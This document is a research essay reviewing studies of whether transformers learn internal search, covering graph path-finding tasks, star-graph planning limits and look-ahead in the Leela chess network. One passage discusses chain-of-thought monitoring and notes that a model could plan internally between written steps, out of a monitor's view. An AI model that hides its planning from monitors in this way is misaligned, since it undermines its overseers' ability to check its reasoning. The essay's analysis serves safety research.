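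The dullness of text produced by beam search isn't strong evidence against Maxwell's argument either, because the search could still improve a prediction if the model used it only to adjust the probability of the next word. But Maxwell accepted that the surprises in human writing count against the claim, because a beam keeps the predictable continuations.

### An experiment with sampled futures

Maxwell suggested building the amplified model and testing whether it gives real text a higher probability. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) seem to have run the closest experiment, in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*. They first trained an ordinary transformer, then used it to sample five continuations of five tokens each at every position. One or two extra layers attended to these continuations before predicting the next token, and learned how to use the continuations. Unlike beam search,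 this method samples continuations at random instead of keeping the most probable ones.

Du and colleagues also give a reason why look-ahead might help. When a writer or other agent pursues a goal, the goal may be simple even though the choice at each step looks complicated. A model can then either plan towards the goal or store the results of that planning in its weights, but storing them may take a very large network and a lot of data. For some kinds of sequence, scoring a complete sequence is quick, but computing the exact probability of the next token is infeasible under common assumptions in complexity theory. A limited network therefore can't always be the ideal predictor described in capybaralet's objection.

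In one task used by Du and colleagues, the sequences are strings of 15 bits, and strings that violate fewer of 64 logical conditions are more probable. Checking one string is easy, but the exact probability of the next bit depends on every way of completing the string. They trained separate models on 50 sets of conditions and measured how often the models predicted the next bit correctly.

| Model | Accuracy |
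| --- | --- |
| 3 ordinary layers | 87.5% |
| 4 ordinary layers | 87.8% |
| 5 ordinary layers | 88.6% |
| 3 ordinary layers and 1 look-ahead layer | 88.9% |

One look-ahead layer performed about as well as two ordinary ones. The result was similar when models had to fill in missing letters in English words or inflect words in 52 languages, for example by turning "spark" into "sparking".

But the model may not have been using the continuations it had sampled. Du and colleagues tested this by making them almost random. This barely affected accuracy on the bit strings and the missing letters, so the gain on those tasks probably came from having extra positions to compute with. Accuracy on inflection fell quickly, which suggests that the content of the continuations mattered there.

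The inflection result gives Maxwell some support. The continuations came from the model itself, so they contained no new evidence about the text, yet they helped an imperfect predictor. But the models were tiny, with vectors of 16 or 24 entries, and Du and colleagues didn't test open-ended text. Their method was also about 60 times slower, and it generated the continuations outside the main prediction, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model would learn to do the same within one pass.

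*Thinking into the Future* (2026) also uses extra computation to look ahead. It argues that next-token training makes a model commit at every step without exploring several continuations. Its method feeds the model's internal vectors back in for several steps before the model chooses a token, and trains the resulting predictions on the tokens that actually follow. This clearly improved performance on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning test called ProsQA, which suggests that the usual single pass leaves room for improvement on tasks that need planning. But a model trained to predict one correct future doesn't necessarily keep several alternatives the way beam search does.

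### Maxwell's proposed remedies

Maxwell also suggested ways to remove the incentive for internal search. One was to train models to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which leaves less to gain from looking ahead. Another was to compute the amplified model's prediction before each training update and skip the update if it would move the model towards that prediction. This would slow training, and Maxwell acknowledged that it could also miss forms of optimization that don't resemble look-ahead.

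A commenter who worked on language models wanted a setting where internal search reliably develops, so that researchers could measure whether such remedies prevent it. Maxwell proposed the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The model would learn to predict the best route one city at a time, from examples where always going to the nearest city gives a poor route. Maxwell expected GPT to prefer heuristics where they work, so the problems should have little structure for heuristics to exploit. Training should start with easy cases and gradually move to harder ones.

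## Do transformers trained on graph problems learn to search?

Finding a route through a graph is simpler than the travelling salesman problem, and several research groups have trained transformers to do it. A program can generate millions of these problems, set how many steps each requires, and check every answer. Some small transformers learned procedures that work on almost any graph of a given size. Others learned shortcuts or never did better than guessing, and the outcome depended heavily on the graphs in the training data.

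### Telling a search from a shortcut

A network that picks the right road at every junction of a map may have searched the map, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as that the right road usually leads to a busy junction. If it searched, its internal vectors should represent roads it didn't choose, and it should apply some score or test to them, such as whether the goal lies further along. Changing those representations or the result of the test should change its choice. The procedure should also work on new maps that need more steps than those in training, at least until the network runs out of layers. A shortcut could meet one of these four conditions but probably not all of them.

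These conditions assume that we would recognise the alternatives if we saw them. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) doubt that we would. They note that familiar algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to refine the set, but that people disagree about whether natural selection or gradient descent counts as search. A definition based only on narrowing down possibilities would be too broad, because it would include image classifiers, which reduce a huge range of pictures to one label, and few people would call that a search.

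A definition of search based on listing complete solutions would leave out much of how people search. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan must address, and someone planning a long trip can assume it will involve a flight before comparing routes. If a network searched over threats, a researcher who looked only for candidate moves would miss the search. A negative result may therefore mean only that the network stores its alternatives in an unexpected form.

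Positive results can mislead too. NicholasKees and janus discuss probes for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero, and point out that such a probe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board. It is also hard to intervene on one such feature without disturbing others.

Looking for the parts of a search separately makes the question more manageable. Graph problems suit this approach because the alternatives are nodes, the natural test is whether a node leads to the goal, and each plausible algorithm implies something specific about what the network should store at each position.

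### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt listed the tree's edges in random order, then the goal, which was always a leaf, and then the root. The model output the path from root to goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

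At every fork, the network has to work out which child leads to the goal before it writes the next node. Searching forward from the root would require exploring both branches. But every node in a tree has only one parent, so a network that starts at the goal can follow parents back to the root without choosing between branches. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network does this, and call the method backward chaining.

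In the five-node tree from earlier, R links to E and F, E links to G and H, and the goal in this example is H. The head in layer 1 copies the start of each link to the position of its end, much like a previous-token head, so the position of H now also contains E. The same head copies the goal to the last position. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the link that ends in H and fetches E. In layer 3, it finds the link that ends in E and fetches R. The path is currently at R, so the next node must be E.

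Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. A deduction head finds the end of a link and copies the start, which comes just before it, whereas an induction head copies what comes after a match. The first layer joins the start and end of each link, which leaves a six-layer model at most five steps up the tree.

A probe could read a whole link from the position of its end after layer 1, but not before. Causal scrubbing provides stronger evidence. In this form of activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their account is right. In this account, the head in layer 4 fetches the node three links above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. When Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps, the network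 kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five links, so anything else in the swapped outputs mattered very little.

On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at other positions, and the last position merges the partial paths. If that isn't enough, the network checks whether the children of the current node are endpoints. In a binary tree this can determine the next step, because if one child is an endpoint other than the goal, the goal must be below the other child. The deduction-head account still fits the first four layers on these long paths, but not the last two.

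Backward chaining follows a single route, like the lookbacks described earlier, and rejects no alternatives. The check on the children is closer to search because it tests the options at a fork, but it looks only one step ahead. A network can therefore find paths almost perfectly with very little searching, because the task has an easier solution.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Working backward from the goal is no longer easy when a node can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained networks on directed graphs of this kind, without cycles, to predict the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, a network can rule them all out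 by looking two steps ahead, however far away the goal is.

In plain random graphs, the lookahead is usually only 1 or 2. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. Their networks had six layers, one head per layer and no causal mask. They trained each on 883 million examples, with at most 41 nodes per graph. The network trained on plain random graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some of these problems. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on every type of test graph. When the balanced data only included lookaheads up to 12, the network could still solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not higher.

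Saparov and colleagues suspected that the network stores, at each node's position, the set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, a position reads the set stored at a node on the edge of its own set and adds it to its own. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, the layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. Each layer can at most double the range of the sets, as in the doubling method. The network can also do this backwards, storing the nodes that can reach each node.

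They tested the idea by reconstructing the network's computation for one input at a time. Starting in the last layer, they set each attention weight to zero or raised it to the largest value in its row, and marked the weights whose change lowered the score of the network's answer. They raised weights because some positions attended to everything except one node, and the missing attention conveyed information about that node. They then repeated the process backward through the earlier layers.

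Saparov and colleagues next investigated why each marked position read from the other. They replaced a node's name with an unused one, or removed a position's encoding, and checked whether the query or the key changed enough to affect the match. Then, working from the first layer up, they kept a read only if both positions could already have received the information it depended on. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken chain of merges led from that node's position to the final answer.

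Saparov and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 inputs. They found path merging in almost all the examples they gave the trained networks, but not in an untrained network. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. These networks had more layers than they needed for graphs of this size, so training didn't reward them for merging as fast as possible. Saparov and colleagues think this slower merging explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14.

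The method discards all reads except merges and copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal. It can therefore show that path merging contributes to the answer, but it can't rule out other contributions. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also use other heuristics.

Path merging does well on the four conditions. The sets include nodes on wrong branches, and the test is whether a set contains the goal. The interventions show that the merges affect the answer, and the network can go slightly beyond its training range. But path merging never ranks nodes or drops any, and it selects only once, at the end, so it resembles exhaustive breadth-first search more than best-first or beam search.

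### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks of a fixed size from 14 random starting points for each graph size, using 236 million examples per network. As the maximum number of nodes increased, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero, even though a procedure that works on graphs with 41 nodes should also work on larger ones.

Larger networks didn't solve the problem. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, they reached a mediocre solution sooner, but Saparov and colleagues saw no relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to find the full solution. Rotary position embeddings made no difference, and neither did writing the links as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

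Breaking the search into written steps helped only partly. In one version, the network saw the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far and had to name the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size in the experiment, but larger graphs still took more training. In another version, the network alternated between selecting a visited node with unexplored children and naming one of those children. This task also got harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned the depth-first version from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they had no advantage overall.

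These networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

### Tripling the distance in each layer

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a more exact account of when training finds a general method. Their networks receive a table of all the links in an undirected graph and must output, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes got nearly every new graph of the same kind completely right. But it got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten nodes with every node linked to all the others in its group.

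To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer. Its attention has no softmax, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding to it. Let A be the table of links, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 1 for each node paired with itself. Each node's vector at the start consists of its own identity and its row of A. With suitable weights, the table of attention scores in the first layer is

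I + A²

where I pairs each node only with itself. The score is positive if two nodes are the same or have a neighbour in common, so attention can reach two links away. Each node then copies the neighbours of every node it attends to, which adds a third link:

(I + A²)A = A + A³

An entry of A³ is positive exactly when a path of at most three links connects the two nodes. In the next layer, the query, the key and the value each cover three links, so the result covers nine. L layers can therefore connect nodes up to 3^L links apart. The reach triples with each layer, rather than doubling, because the two nodes' ranges only need to touch, and the copied value then extends the reach further.

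Ye and colleagues also prove that a network of this type can't do better if all its weights are zero or positive. Any such network makes an error on some graph where the shortest path between the two connected nodes farthest apart is 3^L + 1 links long. In experiments where the weights could also be negative, simplified networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, but unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links.

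### How hard examples teach a shortcut

The ends of each of the two ten-node chains are nine links apart, so a two-layer network is deep enough to solve them. The failure must therefore come from what the network learned.

Ye and colleagues show that, if the network treats all node names alike, its weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between nodes with neighbours in common, and so carries out the method above. The other ignores which nodes are linked to each other and adds up totals over the whole graph, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many links. This works well on typical random graphs, but fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, where every node has many links but no path joins the groups.

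The training graphs determine which part the network relies on. When two nodes are connected but more than 3^L links apart, the first part, the general method, can't detect the path. Only the shortcut can raise that pair's score, so training strengthens it. When a graph has separate pieces, the shortcut wrongly connects nodes in different pieces, so training weakens it. If most graphs have no connected nodes more than 3^L links apart, the weakening outweighs the strengthening and the general method remains. The proof assumes nonnegative weights, the symmetry between node names and a particular loss function, but Ye and colleagues observed roughly the same split in networks they trained without these restrictions on the weights.

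The account suggests removing the graphs that the network can't solve from the training data. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with a longest distance of at most nine links solved the two-chain graphs, while one trained on all graphs still failed. Training still worked when the data included a small share of graphs that the network couldn't solve.

Leaving out too many hard graphs also hurt performance. A one-layer network can handle distances of up to three links, but when Ye and colleagues trained it only on graphs with distances of up to two, it failed to generalise to longer chains. The best training set included graphs up to the network's limit and none beyond it.

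### Connectivity without any search

In some graphs, a network can answer questions about paths without following any links. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained a four-layer transformer on many pairs of nodes from one fixed graph, then tested it on pairs left out of training. Each prompt contained only the names of two nodes, not the graph, and the model had to answer whether a path led from the first to the second.

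One type of graph was a grid in which every link leads one step to the right or one step up. A path from one node to another exists exactly when the second node is neither to the left of the first nor below it. A network that learns each node's coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by comparing them. The networks became nearly perfect on these grids, and larger networks did better. Grids with more dimensions were harder.

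The other type consisted of separate chains. No single number per node is enough for these graphs, because a node's place in its chain doesn't show how it relates to nodes in other chains. With ten chains, the networks reached about 60 per cent accuracy on graphs with 50 nodes, about 80 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 200 or more. Graphs with more nodes had longer chains and more connected pairs to learn from, but making the network larger didn't improve accuracy.

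Roy and Saparov didn't examine the networks' internal vectors, so the idea that the networks learned coordinates is inferred from which graphs were easy for them. It would explain why a larger graph can be easier for these networks, whereas larger graphs were harder for the networks that had to read a new graph from each prompt. A network could therefore answer questions about paths with high accuracy without ever representing a path.

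### Star graphs

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task with an obvious, easy solution that training fails to find. The task uses star-shaped graphs, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central start node. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the network has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

Only the first step is difficult, since all the arms look alike from the centre. As in the trees, the network can start at the goal and follow its arm back to the centre without meeting a fork. Still, transformers failed completely on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. So did Mamba, a design that reads text with a fixed-size memory instead of attention.

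Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, a training procedure in which the network sees the correct earlier nodes while it learns to predict each node. Suppose the path is S, A, B, C. The network can predict B by looking up the link that starts at A and copying its other end, and it can predict C from B in the same way. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

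The cheat is a single retrieval step, so the network learns it quickly. After that, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to plan. The only remaining training signal comes from predicting the first node, A, which requires tracing the whole arm in one pass. The network ends up able to follow any arm but can't tell which one to take. With five arms, guessing gives the right path 20 per cent of the time.

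Failing to learn to plan is a different problem from making errors that build up over a long text. A model that gets each token wrong 1 per cent of the time will make at least one error in 87 per cent of 200-token answers. A program that checks the output and backtracks might correct those errors, but it can't recover a plan that the model never learned to make.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found two changes that helped. Networks learned the task when they wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, because each step is then an easy lookup. Training the network to predict the whole path at once, without showing it the earlier nodes, worked in some settings, though *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it didn't work consistently. That paper also describes how the task became a counterexample to the claim that predicting the next token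 is enough to learn anything.

### The depth ceiling

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs to measure how many planning steps a model can learn to make in one forward pass. They asked the model only for the first node on the correct arm, so it could not use the Clever Hans cheat. Each graph had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms, with m nodes per arm. They left out m = 2 because the first node is then a direct neighbour of the goal, and one lookup finds it. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it credit only for the final answer.

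To compare graphs with different numbers of arms, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score. With k arms, it is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 0.7 gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as able to plan m steps if it does better than chance for at least one number of arms, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that the result is luck. This is a generous criterion, since a model can pass it and still be wrong most of the time.

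The first transformer, trained from scratch, had eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. At three steps, it was perfect with two to five arms, which shows that the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported isn't total. At four steps, its skill was about zero. Networks with 16 or 32 layers, more heads or longer vectors did no better.

The training curves suggest why. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. With ten arms, it didn't learn to name a neighbour at all.

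Even much larger language models learned at most two more steps than this when fine-tuned on the task, and the smallest of them learned no additional steps.

| Model | Training | Most steps learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three examples in the prompt | 7 |

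The larger models handled many arms better. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved three-step graphs with ten arms, on which the small transformer had failed. Near the limit of what the models could solve, success was erratic. At five steps, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five arms but not those with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only on those with four. A two-arm graph has fewer nodes than a four-arm graph of the same depth, so graph size can't explain this pattern, but chance in the training process may.

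OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting alone, with its reasoning switched off. It reached five steps without examples and seven with three solved examples in the prompt, though with the examples its average skill fell from 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six. Fine-tuning might raise the limit, so they treat seven as a lower bound on what the model could learn. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and there don't seem to be published results on this test for later models.

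### Signs of backtracking

Models could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. Qwen3-32B never beat chance when trained on six-step graphs, but after training on five-step graphs it beat chance at up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues give eight as the overall maximum in their summary, but they also report that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine. In either case, the models had learned a method they could extend, which is hard to explain as memorisation.

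The errors at greater depths support this. The fine-tuned models often named a node on the correct arm but too far out, as if they had started at the goal and stopped before reaching the centre. Such nodes made up 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model that was guessing would instead name a random neighbour of the centre.

Xu and colleagues also measured what share of the last position's attention to the links in the small transformer went to links on the correct arm. If the network attended equally to all k arms, this share would be 1/k. The share was close to 1/k whenever the network failed. When the network succeeded with three or more arms, the share was well above 1/k, and with four or five arms the attention moved from the goal in the early layers towards the centre in later ones. With two arms, the share stayed at about a half even when the network succeeded, perhaps because it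 can follow one arm and choose the other if the goal isn't there.

These patterns fit backward chaining, but Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on the heads as Brinkmann and colleagues did. If the network does trace back from the goal along the goal's arm, it never considers the other arms. What Xu and colleagues call "latent planning" would then be a chain of lookups, and the depth ceiling would be a limit on how long a chain a model can learn rather than a direct measure of how many alternatives it can compare.

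### Writing the steps out

The ceiling disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained the models to list the nodes from the goal back to the centre before answering. All the Qwen models solved 20-step graphs, the longest in the experiment, after about 20 training updates. The small transformer also solved most 20-step graphs but failed when the graphs had ten arms. Each written step needs only one lookup, and *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a single layer is enough for this. Its one-layer transformer writes the path from the goal to the root of a tree, and can also find the path from root to goal in two stages.

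Xu and colleagues also tried to get the network to compute the written steps internally, by starting with the full list and removing one node at a time from the front. The small transformer then solved six-step graphs with two arms, although it had never learned more than three steps on its own. With three or more arms, it still failed beyond three steps.

They see the ceiling as good news for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If a model can't plan far ahead internally, it has to write out any complicated plan. This inference goes well beyond star graphs, which deliberately contain no hints about the right direction. Real problems often contain such hints, which may help a model get further. A model could also take several steps internally between one written step and the next.

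### Why the results differ

The studies appear to disagree. Transformers fail on star graphs with four steps, but a small transformer handles a lookahead of 14 in more complicated graphs.

The networks that failed at four steps had at least eight layers, and according to Ye and colleagues, two can be enough for nine links, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failure. Xu and colleagues' small transformer could also carry out a six-step method once it had learned one from the written steps, at least with two arms. They therefore distinguish between whether a network can carry out a method and whether training can discover it.

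A solution is hard to discover on their task because partial progress doesn't improve the network's predictions. A network that traces the goal back two steps out of five still has to guess the arm. Muşat's networks failed for the same reason when they had to output only the end of a three-hop chain. In the balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues, by contrast, the first merges already help on problems with a lookahead of 1 or 2, and each harder problem needs only a little more of the same computation. A network that Saparov and colleagues trained on stars with arms of many different lengths did reasonably well even on their balanced graphs, so the star shape itself isn't the obstacle.

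The same idea may explain why teacher forcing worked on trees and failed on stars. Both tasks require the whole path from the start to the goal, but on a star only the first node requires a choice. On a tree, the path usually passes several forks, each closer to the goal than the last. Choosing the right branch at the last fork may require tracing back only one step from the goal, so most training examples contain easier versions of the same problem. This explanation fits both results, but Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test it.

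Easy examples don't fully solve the problem, though. Ye and colleagues found that examples too hard for a network can teach it a shortcut, and Saparov and colleagues' networks rarely learned the task on larger graphs, even with balanced data. It's also unclear how much the training data limit large language models. GPT-5.4 didn't train on star graphs of a single depth, and its ordinary training may well have included many short chains of reasoning, but it still got no further than seven steps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on only one depth at a time. Fine-tuning the same models on a mixture of depths would show how much of the limit on search depth comes from the choice of examples.

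## Does a chess-playing transformer look ahead?

Researchers trained most of the networks in the graph studies just for those experiments, whereas Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a program that people use to play chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's neural network works out later moves before it chooses the next one.

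Chess suits this question because strong play seems to need look-ahead. Human players and hand-written chess programs work through future moves, so researchers know roughly what to look for. But a network could also learn to recognise good moves from the arrangement of the pieces, without looking ahead. For example, it could recognise a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, by its distinctive shape.

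Leela normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by its network. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version of this network, with no search outside the network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

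The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 24 heads per layer. Its input sequence has one position for each of the board's 64 squares. It has no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

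Leela's training favours look-ahead more than a language model's does, because the network learned to match the results of tree searches that an earlier network had guided. Maxwell worried that training might push a model towards the predictions of a search-amplified version of itself, and Leela's training is designed to do something like this.

### Choosing the puzzles

In these studies, a move is one turn by one player, so the player who starts makes the first and third moves. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The first move gives away a knight, which makes sense only because of the third move.

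Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for ones that simple rules of thumb wouldn't solve. They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent. The weak network had to give the opponent's expected reply at least 50 per cent, because the third move is hard to predict if the reply is uncertain.

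Filtering left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the original set. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply goes to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the share was 47 per cent. The results therefore concern difficult, forced lines and don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

### Which squares matter

For activation patching, each puzzle needs a second board that is almost the same but has a different best move. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each board, such as adding or removing a pawn, and picked one that made Leela stop choosing the original correct move but hardly affected the weak network's output. In the example, the change is on h6, on the rook's line up the board from h4.

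Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the vector at one square, in one layer, with the vector from the altered board. In the example, replacing a vector in the early layers had the largest effect at h6, because the boards differ there. In the middle layers, the largest effect was at h4, where the rook will land on the third move. In the late layers, the largest effect was at g6, where the network computes the score for the knight's move.

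The same pattern appeared across the dataset. Jenner and colleagues measured the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the two target squares. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

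When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, that square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse.

### From the future square to the present one

If the move to g6 depends on the rook's later move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Head 12 in layer 12 often carries information this way. Its attention pattern has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight is the one with which the first move's target square attends to the third move's target square.

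This weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, the effect of setting the single weight to zero was smaller than 1.5, so the head can't be the only route.

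Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In the example, the researchers would stop all the rook heads from reading h4 from any square except d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the move to h4, but these heads couldn't carry information about what the rook attacks from there.

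The test used puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move, so that there was something left to work out. The blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of them. Blocking heads for a different type of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

### Reading off the third move

The last test used a probe to recover the third move. In the example, the probe takes the vector at g6 and gives every square y the score

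(U x_y) · (V x_g6)

where x is the residual stream at a square, and U and V are matrices learned from other puzzles. This has the same form as an attention score. After a softmax, h4 should have the highest probability. A second probe of the same kind then uses the vector at h4 to find d4, where the rook comes from.

After layer 12, the probe found the third move's target square in 92 per cent of test puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, it found the square in only 15 per cent. The probe's accuracy must therefore come partly from what the network learned. But the random network is an easy baseline to beat, since it has learned nothing about chess. A network that recognised the whole tactic as a familiar pattern might also encode the target square without looking ahead.

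### One line or several?

Together, the tests support the claim that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that Leela compares lines of play, a process that Jenner and colleagues say one might call search. The researchers chose puzzles with a single best line, so the tests couldn't have revealed a comparison. A network could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, play a safe move without examining any other.

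The experiments also don't establish the order of the computation. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive checkmate and find a move that prepares it, or it might start from each possible move and evaluate what follows. The first method resembles the backward chaining in trees, and the second is closer to what a chess program does.

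Jenner also described an unpublished test on a few puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate. The network still evaluated the board as winning when the researchers disrupted either move alone, but disrupting both lowered the evaluation by more than the two separate effects combined. This would be expected if the network takes the better of two options, as a search does when it passes scores back up a tree, but also if it has two separate pattern detectors, either of which can signal a win. The researchers never found a rigorous way to repeat the test on many puzzles.

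The effects are often large but inconsistent. Jenner said that some puzzles showed almost no effect even after filtering. He said he could explain away the ones he examined, but that readers might reasonably not be convinced. The effects are also weaker when the opponent replies on a different square. In those puzzles, cutting the single weight in head 12 did less than cutting all the others. The head may be specialised for sacrifices.

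### Longer lines and a second branch

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move's target square better from the trained network than from an untrained one, but its accuracy was low, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

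Head 12 responded most strongly when the player moved to a square, the opponent moved to the same square, and the player then moved elsewhere. It responded whether this happened on moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so the network seems to reuse part of its method at different depths. But head 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't, which looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms than one general routine.

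Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, A and B, whose first moves Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. In puzzles where both lines began with the sequence described above, head 12 carried information back along each line separately.

This is the best evidence that Leela represents more than one future in a single pass, but the result doesn't require much comparison between moves. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. Leela could score each move separately, based partly on that move's follow-up, and leave the selection to the final softmax. It would then have several scored alternatives, but Cruz's test doesn't show that it uses those scores to decide which lines to extend further.

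### The best move at each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how Leela's choice of move changes from layer to layer. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point and had the network's output stage choose a move from what the earlier layers had produced. The table shows the move probabilities for a puzzle in which Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6.

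| Move | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight to g3 (correct) | 7.6% | 26.7% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 49.2% | 87.5% |
| Queen takes on d2 | 26.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Queen to g1 | 6.5% | 22.7% | 49.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Rook to h6 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 51.7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

Early layers favour captures, and layer 9 favours a check that loses the queen. Layer 12 favours moving the rook to h6, which Sandmann and colleagues interpret as an attempt to build pressure along that side of the board. This is also the third move of the solution. If Leela stores future moves at their target squares, the output stage may be decoding this later move as the one to play now.

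Across many boards, the spread of the move probabilities was about the same at every layer, and the ranking of the moves was almost unrelated to the final ranking until the last few layers. This is some evidence against a beam search that narrows down first moves layer by layer, although the network could store its candidates in a form that the output stage can't read.

Playing strength also rose late. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 1117 after layer 11, 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The sharp rise begins in the layer where head 12 moves information back from the third move, though many other components also act in that layer.

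### Correct solutions that the network discards

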